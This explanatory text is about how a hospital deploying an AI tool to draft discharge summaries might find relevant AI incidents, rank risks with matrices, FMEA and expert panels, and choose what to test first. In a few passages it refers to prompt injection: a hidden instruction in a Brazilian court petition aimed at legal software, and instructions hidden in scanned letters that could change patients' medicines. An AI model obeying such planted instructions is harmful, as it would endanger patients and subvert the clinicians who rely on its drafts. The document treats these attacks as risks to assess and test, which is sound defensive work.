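The approach resembles a search technique called Hypothetical Document Embeddings, which rewrites a question as a plausible answer before searching, on the premise that answers resemble other answers more than they resemble questions. Kornilova and colleagues give the example of a code-completion tool that produced unlicensed code. A search can find this incident for a company that uses a different product, as long as that product also suggests code to developers while they type.

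For the hospital, the statement might be "drafts discharge summaries from patients' hospital records for clinicians to check". For Incident 1695, in which a scribe added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms, it might be "drafts notes of consultations for doctors to add to patients' records". The second statement leaves out the false claim, which makes the similarity between the two jobs much clearer.

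A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose each vector has only three numbers, which measure how much a system's purpose involves health care, writing records and advising the public. The hospital's tool is (3, 4, 0), the scribe is (4, 3, 0) and a chatbot that gives health advice is (3, 0, 4). All three vectors have length 5.

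- Tool and scribe: (12 + 12 + 0) ÷ 25 = 0.96
- Tool and chatbot: (9 + 0 + 0) ÷ 25 = 0.36

The scribe therefore ranks far above the chatbot. The statements and numbers are illustrative. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers or more, and what each number means is rarely so clear. The score only helps the team decide what to read first, so 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% chance that the hospital will have the same problem.

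The choice of text to compare matters as much as the formula. An earlier AI Incident Database tool accepts any text and returns the most similar incidents, and editors use it to check whether a new submission is already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) also addresses how to link new reports to known incidents. Both methods work well with a description of a failure, but a hospital that has not launched its AI system has only a description of how the system should work.

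*RiskNet* (2026) searches for related news reports in two ways and merges the results. One search compares the full text, and the other compares a short, structured account of who was involved, what happened and why, without background details. The hospital could similarly search once with its purpose statement and once with a failure it fears, such as "a summary tells a family doctor to continue a drug that the hospital had stopped".

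The second search matters because systems with different purposes can fail in the same way. The hidden instruction in the Brazilian court petition was aimed at legal software, so an intended-use match would rank it low, although the hospital's tool is open to the same kind of attack. An intended-use match can also rank incidents high when they do not apply. In Incidents 1833 and 1848, healthcare providers allegedly recorded patients' visits with AI scribes, or disclosed the recordings, without consent. These scribes have a very similar purpose to the hospital's tool, but the tool does not record anyone.

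Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misstate a system's purpose. For Incident 827, it could reasonably write either "transcribes speech" or "transcribes medical consultations", and only the second is close to the hospital's use. The method also inherits the database's bias towards events that made the news. Kornilova and colleagues give no figures for how often the top matches are relevant, but the hospital can check this by reading the top 20. It can also read another 20 chosen at random from further down the list. If those are just as useful, the ranking isn't helping.

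The method needs only the information the organisation is willing to disclose. It can also run continuously, so the hospital could receive an alert when a new incident resembles one of its systems.

### Discussing similar cases with stakeholders

After a search returns entries, the people who know the system's setting best still have to judge which ones apply. MITRE's *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) sets out a structured interview for this in four phases. UNDERSTAND establishes what the system does, and IDENTIFY collects the concerns the stakeholder already has. DISCOVER looks for concerns the stakeholder has missed, and PRIORITIZE ranks the results.

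DISCOVER starts with the AI Assurance Landscape, MITRE's map of 11 categories and 66 specific needs. The facilitator explains the map, and the stakeholder finds the needs that best match the concerns already on the list. If the hospital's chief pharmacist worries that drafts won't match the drug charts, that concern might go under "accurate", in the category "effective".

Next, the facilitator presents similar past cases one at a time, explains why each is similar, and asks how relevant it is. Ward and colleagues set a maximum of three cases to avoid overloading people. The facilitator then goes through the 11 categories in turn and asks about needs that nobody has mentioned. For each new concern, the stakeholder explains why it matters, and the facilitator adds the concern and the reason to the list.

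The past cases were to come from a repository of completed interviews, which was still only planned in 2024. Until the repository held more than 25 cases, facilitators were to skim the available cases or match them by sector, application area and type of algorithm. Once it passed that number, Ward and colleagues proposed experimenting with language-model search. The matching categories are broad. The hospital's tool and a chatbot that books appointments would both fall under "health and wellness", "natural language processing" and a form of machine learning.

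The hospital can choose its three cases from public sources instead. The closest is probably one that Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. A London patient was invited to a diabetic screening because a summary in the patient's medical record, generated by an AI tool called Annie, falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also included a made-up hospital address. According to a longer extract from the story published by Patient Safety Learning, the patient had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary left out. NHS officials described the episode as a one-off human error.

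The scribe in Incident 1695 is a good second case because it also put a false statement into a patient's record. The third could be the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374*, in which an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital reportedly led to a potentially inappropriate order of intravenous fluids for a dialysis patient. A clinician intervened in time. A sepsis alert system is very different from one that writes discharge letters, but both rely on a clinician to catch errors.

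Ward and colleagues point out that differences between cases can be as useful as similarities. In the Nevada case, the patient was still in the hospital when the clinician stepped in. A patient whose discharge letter is wrong has usually gone home, and the family doctor reading it may have no other record to compare it with. The hospital therefore has more reason to catch errors before it sends the letter.

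### Using the Landscape as a checklist

*The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) helps identify concerns that do not appear in any past case. Ward, Stanley and colleagues built it from the ten most comprehensive of the roughly 50 documents they had found. They separated ideas that some frameworks combine, such as security and resilience, and merged different names for the same idea. They tested the result with stakeholders, then compared it with a random selection of the remaining frameworks until they found nothing more to change. They used documents available by about mid-2023, so newer concerns may be missing.

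The total of 66 includes repeated names. "Transparent", for example, appears in seven categories, with a different explanation in each. Counting each name once leaves about 50 needs. The questions below are examples.

| Category | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Integrity-enabled | Are the records that the tool reads complete and up to date? |
| Effective | Does every medicine in the draft match the drug chart? |
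| Secure | Can text in a scanned letter change the draft? |
| Governable | Who is responsible if the supplier changes the model? |
| Safe | Which errors could injure a patient? |
| Accountable | How does a patient get a wrong letter corrected? |
| Private | Do patients know that software reads their notes? |
| Interpretable | Can the doctor see where each statement came from? |
| Equitable | Are drafts less accurate for patients who needed an interpreter? |
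| Human-empowered | Do doctors have enough time to check a draft properly? |
| Civil | Will junior doctors still learn to write summaries? |

Some of these questions may never appear in an incident database. For example, a hospital would be unlikely to make the news because its junior doctors had lost practice at summarising cases. The checklist covers many subjects but, unlike an incident search, gives no evidence that any of them has caused trouble. At one minute per need, it also takes more than an hour of the stakeholder's time. MITRE recommends dividing the whole protocol into at least two sessions, preferably three.

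### Comparing the results for the hospital

The table compares a name search with the three methods on the same events. The comparison assumes that the supplier uses an OpenAI model, that the taxonomy filter selects unintentional failures involving false information, and that the catalogue includes every event listed. The results are illustrative judgements, which the team would need to confirm by running the searches.

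| Event | Search for "OpenAI" | Taxonomy filter | Intended-use match | DISCOVER interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie's false summary | Missed | Found | Near the top | Used as a case |
| Scribe's false drug claim (1695) | Missed unless the entry names OpenAI | Found | Near the top | Used as a case |
| Whisper's invented text (827) | Found among many irrelevant entries | Found, if the label is current | Depends on the purpose statement | Could replace the scribe |
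| Sepsis alert (1374) | Missed | Uncertain | Low | Used as a contrasting case |
| Chatbot's medical advice (1281) | Found, but not relevant | Found, but not relevant | Low | Left out |
| Hidden instruction in a court petition (1497) | Missed | Needs the separate search for attacks | Low | "Secure" prompts the same question |
| Scribe recordings disclosed without consent (1848) | Missed | Missed | Near the top | "Private" prompts a related question |

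The hospital should start by searching on intended use, because that puts the closest cases first. It should then filter for attacks, because these depend little on a system's purpose, and take the three most instructive cases to the interview. A team without matching software can do a simpler version by hand by filtering the database, writing a one-line purpose for each of the 100 or so remaining entries, and keeping those whose purpose resembles that of its own system. At a minute per entry, this takes less than two hours.

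### User studies of tools that suggest risks

Researchers have tested software that shows people relevant risks or incidents while they work. An early example is *Farsight* (2024), a tool for people who write prompts for language models. It displays incident reports similar to the prompt and uses a language model to suggest applications, affected people and possible harms.

The study involved 42 Google employees in a range of roles. Without help, each first listed possible harms from an email summariser. They then studied a software feature that detects toxic text, using either Farsight, its simpler version Farsight Lite, or a written guide based on existing methods. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Comparing the two unaided lists showed whether people had learned anything that lasted after the help ended.

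Farsight users listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, Farsight Lite users listed 3.00 more, and the guide's users listed 0.14 fewer. Many Farsight users also began to consider who would use the software and in what situation, whereas earlier they had concentrated on technical faults.

Seven raters with experience in responsible AI scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and neither score changed significantly. People were therefore naming more harms, but not more serious ones. This conclusion is tentative because the raters hardly agreed with one another, with an average weighted kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, and because they were not specialists in the fields where people would use the software.

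The study also supports MITRE's instruction to explain why a case is similar. Participants assessing the toxic-text detector often saw an incident about bias in software that judges whether text is positive or negative. Some immediately recognized that the detector could be biased in the same way, while others overlooked the incident.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tests a tool that writes a risk report for a particular AI model. The tool searches 2,672 model cards (documents in which developers describe their models) and 649 entries from the AI Incident Database for similar models and incidents. A language model then turns the results into a list of risks, example uses and remedies. Risks that affect more of the example uses, or that have already caused harm, rank higher.

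Before involving users, Rao and colleagues checked the tool against popular model cards. When the version they chose drew on ten similar cards, it suggested 75% of the risks developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. Many of the others may still have been valid, since model cards are often incomplete. In a manual check of the ten most downloaded models, most suggestions were relevant. But the tool also makes clear mistakes, such as listing misleading images as a risk of a model that could not create images.

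In the first user study, 50 developers compared RiskRAG's reports with ordinary model cards while writing emails to request approval for a model in a hiring system. The developers preferred RiskRAG 74% of the time. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the cards. The scores for relevance to the intended use, 4.27 and 4.04, did not differ statistically significantly. The relevance result matters most to the hospital because it needs relevant risks more than a longer list.

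In the second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a media task. They chose first from short descriptions, then again after reading a risk report and an account of a related incident. Everyone did this once with RiskRAG and once with ordinary model cards. One of the incidents was Incident 732, about Whisper. Three evaluators then counted the risks and remedies in each person's explanation and scored how well it weighed risks against benefits.

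| Group | Explanations with RiskRAG | Preferred RiskRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 38 developers | Significantly more risks and remedies, and better reasoning | 58% |
| 40 designers | Significantly more risks and better reasoning | 63% |
| 37 media professionals | Better, but not significantly | 70% |

Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading either kind of report. The drop was larger with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues interpret the lower confidence as a sign of more careful thinking, which fits the participants' comments. It could also mean that a long list of risks made the decision harder.

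With RiskRAG, 82% of developers changed their minds, compared with 76% with the ordinary cards. The study could not show whether people made better choices, because Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models of similar quality.

Neither Farsight nor RiskRAG has been shown to improve assurance. The Farsight study measured how many harms people listed and how serious those harms seemed, and the RiskRAG studies measured preferences and the quality of explanations. None of these studies followed a system through testing to see whether the team found more faults or prevented more harm. A more direct experiment would give several teams the same system with known faults, show relevant incidents to only half the teams, and count the serious faults each team found in the same amount of time.

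The hospital can collect some evidence of its own by recording in the assurance plan which entry prompted each test and whether the test found a fault. After a year of these records, the team will know which searches were worth repeating.

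## Ranking risks to decide what to evaluate first

By now the hospital's team could easily have 20 or 30 concerns about its tool, and properly testing one could take weeks. PRIORITIZE, the last phase of MITRE's interview protocol, sets the order in which to address them.

### The PRIORITIZE phase

If the list has ten or more needs, Ward and colleagues have the stakeholder rank them from most to least concerning and keep about six. The stakeholder considers what would happen if the need were ignored, how urgent it is, whether it matters at the current stage of development, what resources are available, and whether addressing it would interfere with another need. Nobody has rated severity or likelihood yet, so the stakeholder could discard a rare but grave problem based on a first impression. The hospital can guard against this by asking, for each discarded need, whether neglecting it could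 kill somebody.

For each remaining need, the stakeholder describes the worst credible impact of neglecting it. In MITRE's report template, this is written as an if-then statement, such as "If the draft leaves out a follow-up scan and the doctor does not notice, then a patient's cancer goes untreated for months." The stakeholder then rates the severity and likelihood of that impact and explains each rating. The stakeholder picks one of two likelihood scales and uses it for every need.

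| Level | Severity of the impact | Likelihood per year | Likelihood per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Several severe or catastrophic impacts | More than 100 times | Every use |
| High | Severe or catastrophic (major harm, damage or loss) | 10 to 100 times | Once in 1 to 10 uses |
| Moderate | Serious (significant harm, damage or loss) | 1 to 10 times | Once in 10 to 100 uses |
| Low | Limited (minor harm, damage or loss) | Once in 1 to 10 years | Once in 100 to 1,000 uses |
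| Very Low | Negligible | Less than once in 10 years | Less than once in 1,000 uses |

The facilitator looks up the two ratings in a risk matrix, a table that gives a risk level for each combination of severity and likelihood. MITRE uses the matrix from NIST SP 800-30, the US standards institute's guide to risk assessment.

| Likelihood | Very Low severity | Low severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Very High severity |
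|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| High | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| Moderate | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

In this matrix, a harm with a Very Low likelihood is never rated above Low risk, no matter how many people it could kill. The top two rows are identical, so a harm that happens 20 times a year gets the same rating as an equally severe one that happens 2,000 times.

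Next, the facilitator asks what level of risk the stakeholder would accept for that need. MITRE recommends ordering the needs first by the gap between the risk and this tolerance. Its template scores Very Low as 1, Low as 3, Moderate as 5, High as 7 and Very High as 9, with half-steps in between. A Moderate risk with a Low tolerance therefore has a gap of +2. The stakeholder can change the order but has to explain why.

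Asking about tolerance at this point is risky, because someone who has just seen a rating of High may be tempted to call High acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept at the planning stage, before it analyses any risks. The hospital should likewise write down its tolerances before the session.

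Finally, the stakeholder considers how the ratings would change once the system is in regular use. Suppose the hospital starts with a pilot of 4,000 letters a year. A harm that follows one letter in 2,000 would happen twice a year in the pilot, which is a Moderate likelihood. At the full volume of 40,000 letters a year, it would happen 20 times a year, which is a High likelihood.

### One failure rate, two likelihood ratings

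The choice of likelihood scale can decide whether a risk comes first or last. Suppose 1 in 2,000 signed summaries has a serious omission and, for now, that every such omission causes severe harm. At 40,000 summaries a year, this happens 20 times a year. (These figures and the others for the hospital in this section are illustrative.)

| | Yearly scale | Per-use scale |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 20 times a year | Once in 2,000 uses |
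| Likelihood | High | Very Low |
| Risk if severity is High | High | Low |
| Risk if severity is Moderate | Moderate | Very Low |

If the hospital tolerates a Low risk and rates the severity as High, the omission is four points above tolerance on the yearly scale but exactly at tolerance on the per-use scale. Ward and colleagues warn in a footnote that risk levels from the two scales are not directly comparable and that people's tolerances may also depend on the scale.

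The two scales agree only for a system used 100 times a year, where once in ten uses means ten times a year. The hospital would use its tool 40,000 times a year. At that volume, the lowest per-use category covers everything from no harm to almost 40 harms a year, so most of the differences the team cares about fall within it.

The hospital should therefore use the yearly scale to rank its own risks. The per-use scale is better for comparing two products with different numbers of users, or for judging the danger to one patient. A clinic that writes 400 letters a year with the same tool would expect one severe omission every five years. On the yearly scale this is a Low likelihood and a Low risk, although each patient is in as much danger as at the hospital. If 100 such clinics bought the tool, each could reasonably report a Low risk while their patients together suffered 20 severe harms a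 year, so a supplier should rate the risk across all its customers.

With either scale, the severity and likelihood ratings have to describe the same event. If 20 omissions happen a year but only one in ten delays a patient's treatment, severe harm happens twice a year, so the likelihood and the risk both fall to Moderate. Combining the frequency of a mistake with the severity of its worst outcome is an easy error to make, and it exaggerates the risk.

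### The hospital's first ranking

The table shows how the hospital's six needs might look on the yearly scale, still assuming that all 20 omissions cause severe harm.

| Need | Worst credible impact | Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Tolerance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete summaries | A missing follow-up delays treatment of a serious illness | High | High (20 a year) | High | Low | +4 |
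| Correct medicines | A stopped anticoagulant reappears and a patient bleeds | High | Moderate (4 a year) | Moderate | Low | +2 |
| Security | Instructions hidden in scanned letters change several patients' medicines | Very High | Low (once in 5 years) | Moderate | Low | +2 |
| Equal quality | Patients who needed an interpreter get worse letters and suffer avoidable complications | Moderate | High (30 a year) | Moderate | Low | +2 |
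| Privacy | A letter reveals something a patient asked the hospital to keep private | Moderate | Moderate (5 a year) | Moderate | Moderate | 0 |
| Time saved | Correcting a draft takes longer than writing the letter | Low | Very High (2,000 a year) | Low | Moderate | −2 |

On the per-use scale, the first five impacts would all have a Very Low likelihood. A missing follow-up would then be a Low risk, the same level as a draft that wastes a doctor's time.

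Even on the yearly scale, three needs tie at +2. The team also has to know how much the ratings depend on its guesses. If wrong medicines harmed 11 patients a year instead of four, that risk would rise to High and tie for first. The team should base such guesses on better evidence than a general impression that a failure is common.

### Why incident counts are not probabilities

It is tempting to estimate likelihood by counting entries in a catalogue. But the number of incidents depends on how much people use a system and how often they report problems, as well as on how dangerous each use is. Even with perfect reporting, the team would need to divide the harm by the exposure:

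rate = harm ÷ exposure

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the number of incidents rises while the incident rate falls. The example covers self-driving vehicles on US public roads, and the incidents involved injury or, more often, property damage.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times as many |
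| Miles driven | About 57 million | About 187 million | 3.3 times as many |
| Incidents per million miles | About 9.4 | About 5.4 | Down by about 42% |

The incident figures come from compulsory reports to the federal road-safety regulator, though one crash can appear in several reports. The mileage is less certain. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from figures announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and two estimates of its share of all self-driving miles, 49% and 68%. Using only the 68% share would reduce the 2025 mileage to about 137 million and raise the rate to about 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

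Their other main example is how chatbots respond to people in the US who mention suicide or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful or inadequate responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even though they fell from 60% to 33% of the total. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots.

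Mengesha and colleagues' software found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Its estimate of the number of harms rose much more than the incident count, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users.

Mengesha and colleagues start with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period, so that harm and exposure match. The hospital might ask, "How many of the signed summaries that the tool drafted left out a necessary follow-up this year?" The answers for two periods place the risk in one of four categories.

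| Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Category | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Investigate urgently and consider intervening |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating | Keep monitoring, because safeguards may fail |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating | Protect the people still exposed |
| Falling | Falling | Receding | Further action may be unnecessary |

The categories describe trends, so they are a poor guide to what to test first. A risk labelled "mitigating" can still affect more people. If the hospital halves its omission rate but triples the number of letters, 50% more patients will get a faulty one. Mengesha and colleagues also leave a risk unclassified when the evidence is too weak, as they did for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because nobody can count the attacks that failed or went unnoticed. The hospital can't count such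 attacks by hidden instructions either, so its estimate of one attack in five years is little more than a guess.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether media-based counts at least follow the true trend. They compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The assignments matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

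Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed almost flat. The rate per mile appeared to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning a trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the counts using what they know about how companies deploy the technology. They show how this might work by identifying when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California. But they did the reasoning themselves, so the example does not test how well an independent panel would perform.

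Classification errors distort counts further. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with incident data and adjusts the counts for these errors. If software is right about only 30% of the incidents it puts in a category, the other 70% should not count toward that category. The adjustment is uncertain because, for 16 of the 20 risks, it relies on an assumption about how many incidents the software missed in one part of the data.

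*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that use of AI as a whole is growing substantially faster than incidents. Its incident index combines actual harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits, so it supports only a broad conclusion about the trend and cannot be used to estimate how often a discharge letter goes wrong.

The measure of exposure can also change a ranking. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) notes that airports count local training flights separately from other flights. Ignoring such differences can move an airport several places in a ranking of runway incursions. At the hospital, 30 harms a year among 40,000 letters is a rate of about one in 1,333. If all 30 harms affect patients who needed an interpreter, and those patients receive 4,000 of the letters, their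 rate is about one in 133. The hospital should calculate both rates, because the overall rate doesn't show how much worse the tool is for one group.

Public databases rarely contain the exposure figures a team needs. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting them from organisations that use the systems, through audits and records of failures that somebody caught in time. The hospital can count its drafts and log every correction a clinician makes. Severe harm will usually be too rare to measure directly. Self-driving vehicles would need to travel hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). The hospital can instead measure how often drafts contain errors, then estimate how many errors get past the doctor and how many of those injure someone.

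### MIT's expert ratings

For many risks, nobody has a usable rate, and expert judgement is the main alternative. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess the 24 subdomains in MIT's risk repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

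The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional measures against AI risks and for one with practical, cost-effective measures.

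These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
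| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With practical measures in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The order of the top five means little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05. The averages also hide large differences in the chance of catastrophe. An expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 gives a risk an average severity of 3, as does one who puts 50 points on level 1 and 50 on level 5. For physical harm, level 3 means between 1 and 99 casualties and level 5 means more than a million deaths, so the second expert thinks a catastrophe is far more likely. A team using these results should look at the full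 distributions as well as the averages.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose their experts for their forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. They also found that a risk's rank depended on how they asked about it. Overreliance was 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most.

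The hospital should not copy the panel's order, because the panel assessed harm to society as a whole. Overreliance should rank much higher at a hospital whose main safeguard is a doctor checking each draft. The panel's ratings by sector are more relevant. Health care had a median vulnerability of 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, discrimination, and overreliance and unsafe use. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes these ratings to the immediate harm to people when medical AI fails. The team could use the ratings to check whether it has left a concern off its shortlist, then ask its own doctors and pharmacists to estimate the likelihoods.

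### Risk matrices, multiplied scores and their critics

Even good estimates can produce a bad ranking if the team combines them poorly. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) pointed out that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

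Suppose the hospital defines High severity as 10 to 100 extra days of hospital treatment. One failure happens nine times a year and adds 90 days each time, or 810 days a year. Another happens 11 times a year and adds 11 days each time, or 121 days a year. The NIST matrix rates the first as a Moderate risk, because its likelihood is just below the boundary of ten a year, and the second as High. The hospital would evaluate the second failure first, even though it does less than a sixth as much harm.

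Cox also found that a matrix can be worse than random when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains Cox's reasoning. To illustrate, suppose a team scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and treats anything above 0.5 as high. A failure with two low scores gets a low rating, and a failure with one high score gets a medium rating. Suppose the two scores always add up to 0.75, so that more likely failures are less severe. A failure with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 and gets a low rating. One with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 has an expected harm of only 0.035 but gets a medium rating. Every low-rated failure here has a higher expected harm than every medium-rated one, so a random ranking would be better.

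Talbot (2018), who works in risk management, accepts that matrices can mislead, especially when inexperienced or biased people use them, but still finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and presenting those results clearly. In a later defence, Talbot objects that Cox's paper has only one table defining consequences, which Talbot considers poor, and few descriptions of likelihood. Clear definitions would make ratings more consistent, but the hospital's 810-day failure would still get the lower rating because that error comes from the boundary between two levels.

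Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for examining how each part of a product or process could fail. In its traditional form, the team gives each failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detection is how hard it would be to catch in time. The team then multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

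Rating detection separately is useful for the hospital, because a family doctor can easily miss something that isn't in the letter. But multiplying the ratings can hide the most dangerous failures. For example, a missing follow-up rated 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection would score 216, the same as awkward wording that slows the reader down and is rated 3, 9 and 8.

Multiplying ordinal ratings is a mistake because they show only an order. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. If 3 means a minute's annoyance and 9 means permanent injury, the difference is far more than threefold, and an increase in the occurrence rating from 3 to 9 should not cancel it out. A handbook published jointly by the US and German car industries in 2019 replaced the multiplication with a look-up table that gives most weight to severity. This reduces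 the problem, although the table still has boundaries like those in a matrix.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges and probability distributions instead of labels. The hospital might estimate between 5 and 60 severe omissions a year, most likely 20. This range covers both Moderate and High on the yearly scale, so the team can see that the rating is unsettled. The numbers may still be guesses, but other people can check them against later results.

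Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple models that add up scores can outperform intuition if people compare the models' predictions with what happens. After its first round of tests, the hospital could check whether the failures it rated as frequent were in fact frequent.

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness | Use at the hospital |
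|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Quick sorting and discussion | Similar risks can get different ratings, and very different ones the same | The first meeting |
| FMEA scores | Examining each failure mode and how hard it is to notice | Multiplying ordinal ratings can hide severe failures | Keep the three ratings, but do not multiply them |
| Expert panel | Risks with little or no data | Results depend on who takes part and how the question is worded | Attacks and other failures it cannot count |
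| Estimated rates and ranges | Comparing the amount of harm | Takes longer, and weak data can look precise | The top few risks and any ties |

A sensible compromise is to sort the list with the matrix, then compare estimated ranges for anything near a boundary. This takes little extra time for six needs, and the estimates will still be useful when the test results arrive.

### The cost and value of a test

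The highest-ranked risk is not always the best one to test first. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much it would cost to reduce each risk or whether the available measures work, and they suggest that decision-makers might sometimes prefer to address a moderate risk that is easy to fix. MITRE's protocol lets stakeholders consider resources when they first shorten the list, but it is better to consider cost after rating the risks, so that an expensive test does not make a risk look smaller than it is.

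A test is useful for a decision only if its result could change that decision. If the hospital will have a pharmacist check every medicine list whatever the test shows, a test of how often the tool gets medicines wrong has little value before launch. The team can make a rough comparison by estimating three things for each test:

value per day = chance of changing the plan × harm avoided if the plan changes ÷ days of testing

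Here are illustrative figures for the four needs that exceed the hospital's tolerance. In these figures, ten moderate harms equal one severe harm, a judgement the hospital would have to defend.

| Test | Chance of changing the plan | Severe harms avoided a year if it does | Days | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in scanned letters | 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Missing follow-ups | 50% | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
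| Wrong medicines | 20% | 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Worse letters after interpreted consultations | 50% | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |

The security test moves from a tie for second place to first because it takes only a day and could lead the hospital to keep scanned letters out of the tool. Missing follow-ups come next, but they would still take priority if the team had time for only one substantial test, because testing for them is expected to prevent five severe harms a year (50% of 10), compared with 0.4 for the security test.

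The estimates are too rough to justify choosing between 0.25 and 0.20, but a fourfold difference is usually worth acting on. The estimates should affect only the order of the tests. A risk that exceeds the hospital's tolerance still needs attention before launch, even if it takes a long time to test. With 30 days, the team could finish the first three tests, which take 27 days, but not the fourth. The hospital could then delay the launch, or start without using the tool for patients who need an interpreter and add them once the team has tested their letters.

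## Turning the ranked list into tests

The hospital ranked missing follow-ups first, as a High risk against a Low tolerance. So far the plan contains only a concern and a guess that a patient will be treated late if a draft leaves out a follow-up and the doctor doesn't notice. Before testing this, the team has to write a claim that a test result could show to be false.

### Writing the claim

Robbins and colleagues want the plan's requirements to be testable, so the hospital has to define what counts as a failure. The team could count a follow-up as necessary if a clinician requested or recommended it during the stay and nobody cancelled it. A letter fails if a family doctor reading it couldn't tell what the patient needs and when.

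The threshold comes from the tolerance. For a harm of High severity, a Low tolerance allows less than one case a year, or fewer than 1 in 40,000 letters. The first ranking assumed that every omission causes severe harm. Suppose the hospital's doctors review past cases and judge that at most 1 in 20 would. The hospital can then accept 20 times as many omissions:

(1 ÷ 40,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 20) = 1 ÷ 2,000

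The claim becomes that, with the current version of the tool and the usual check by a doctor, fewer than 1 in 2,000 signed letters from the general wards leave out a necessary follow-up. (The hospital's figures in this section are illustrative.) The claim covers signed letters because an omission that the doctor corrects harms nobody. The 1 in 20 is the least well-supported number in the calculation, so the plan should record who estimated it and from which cases.

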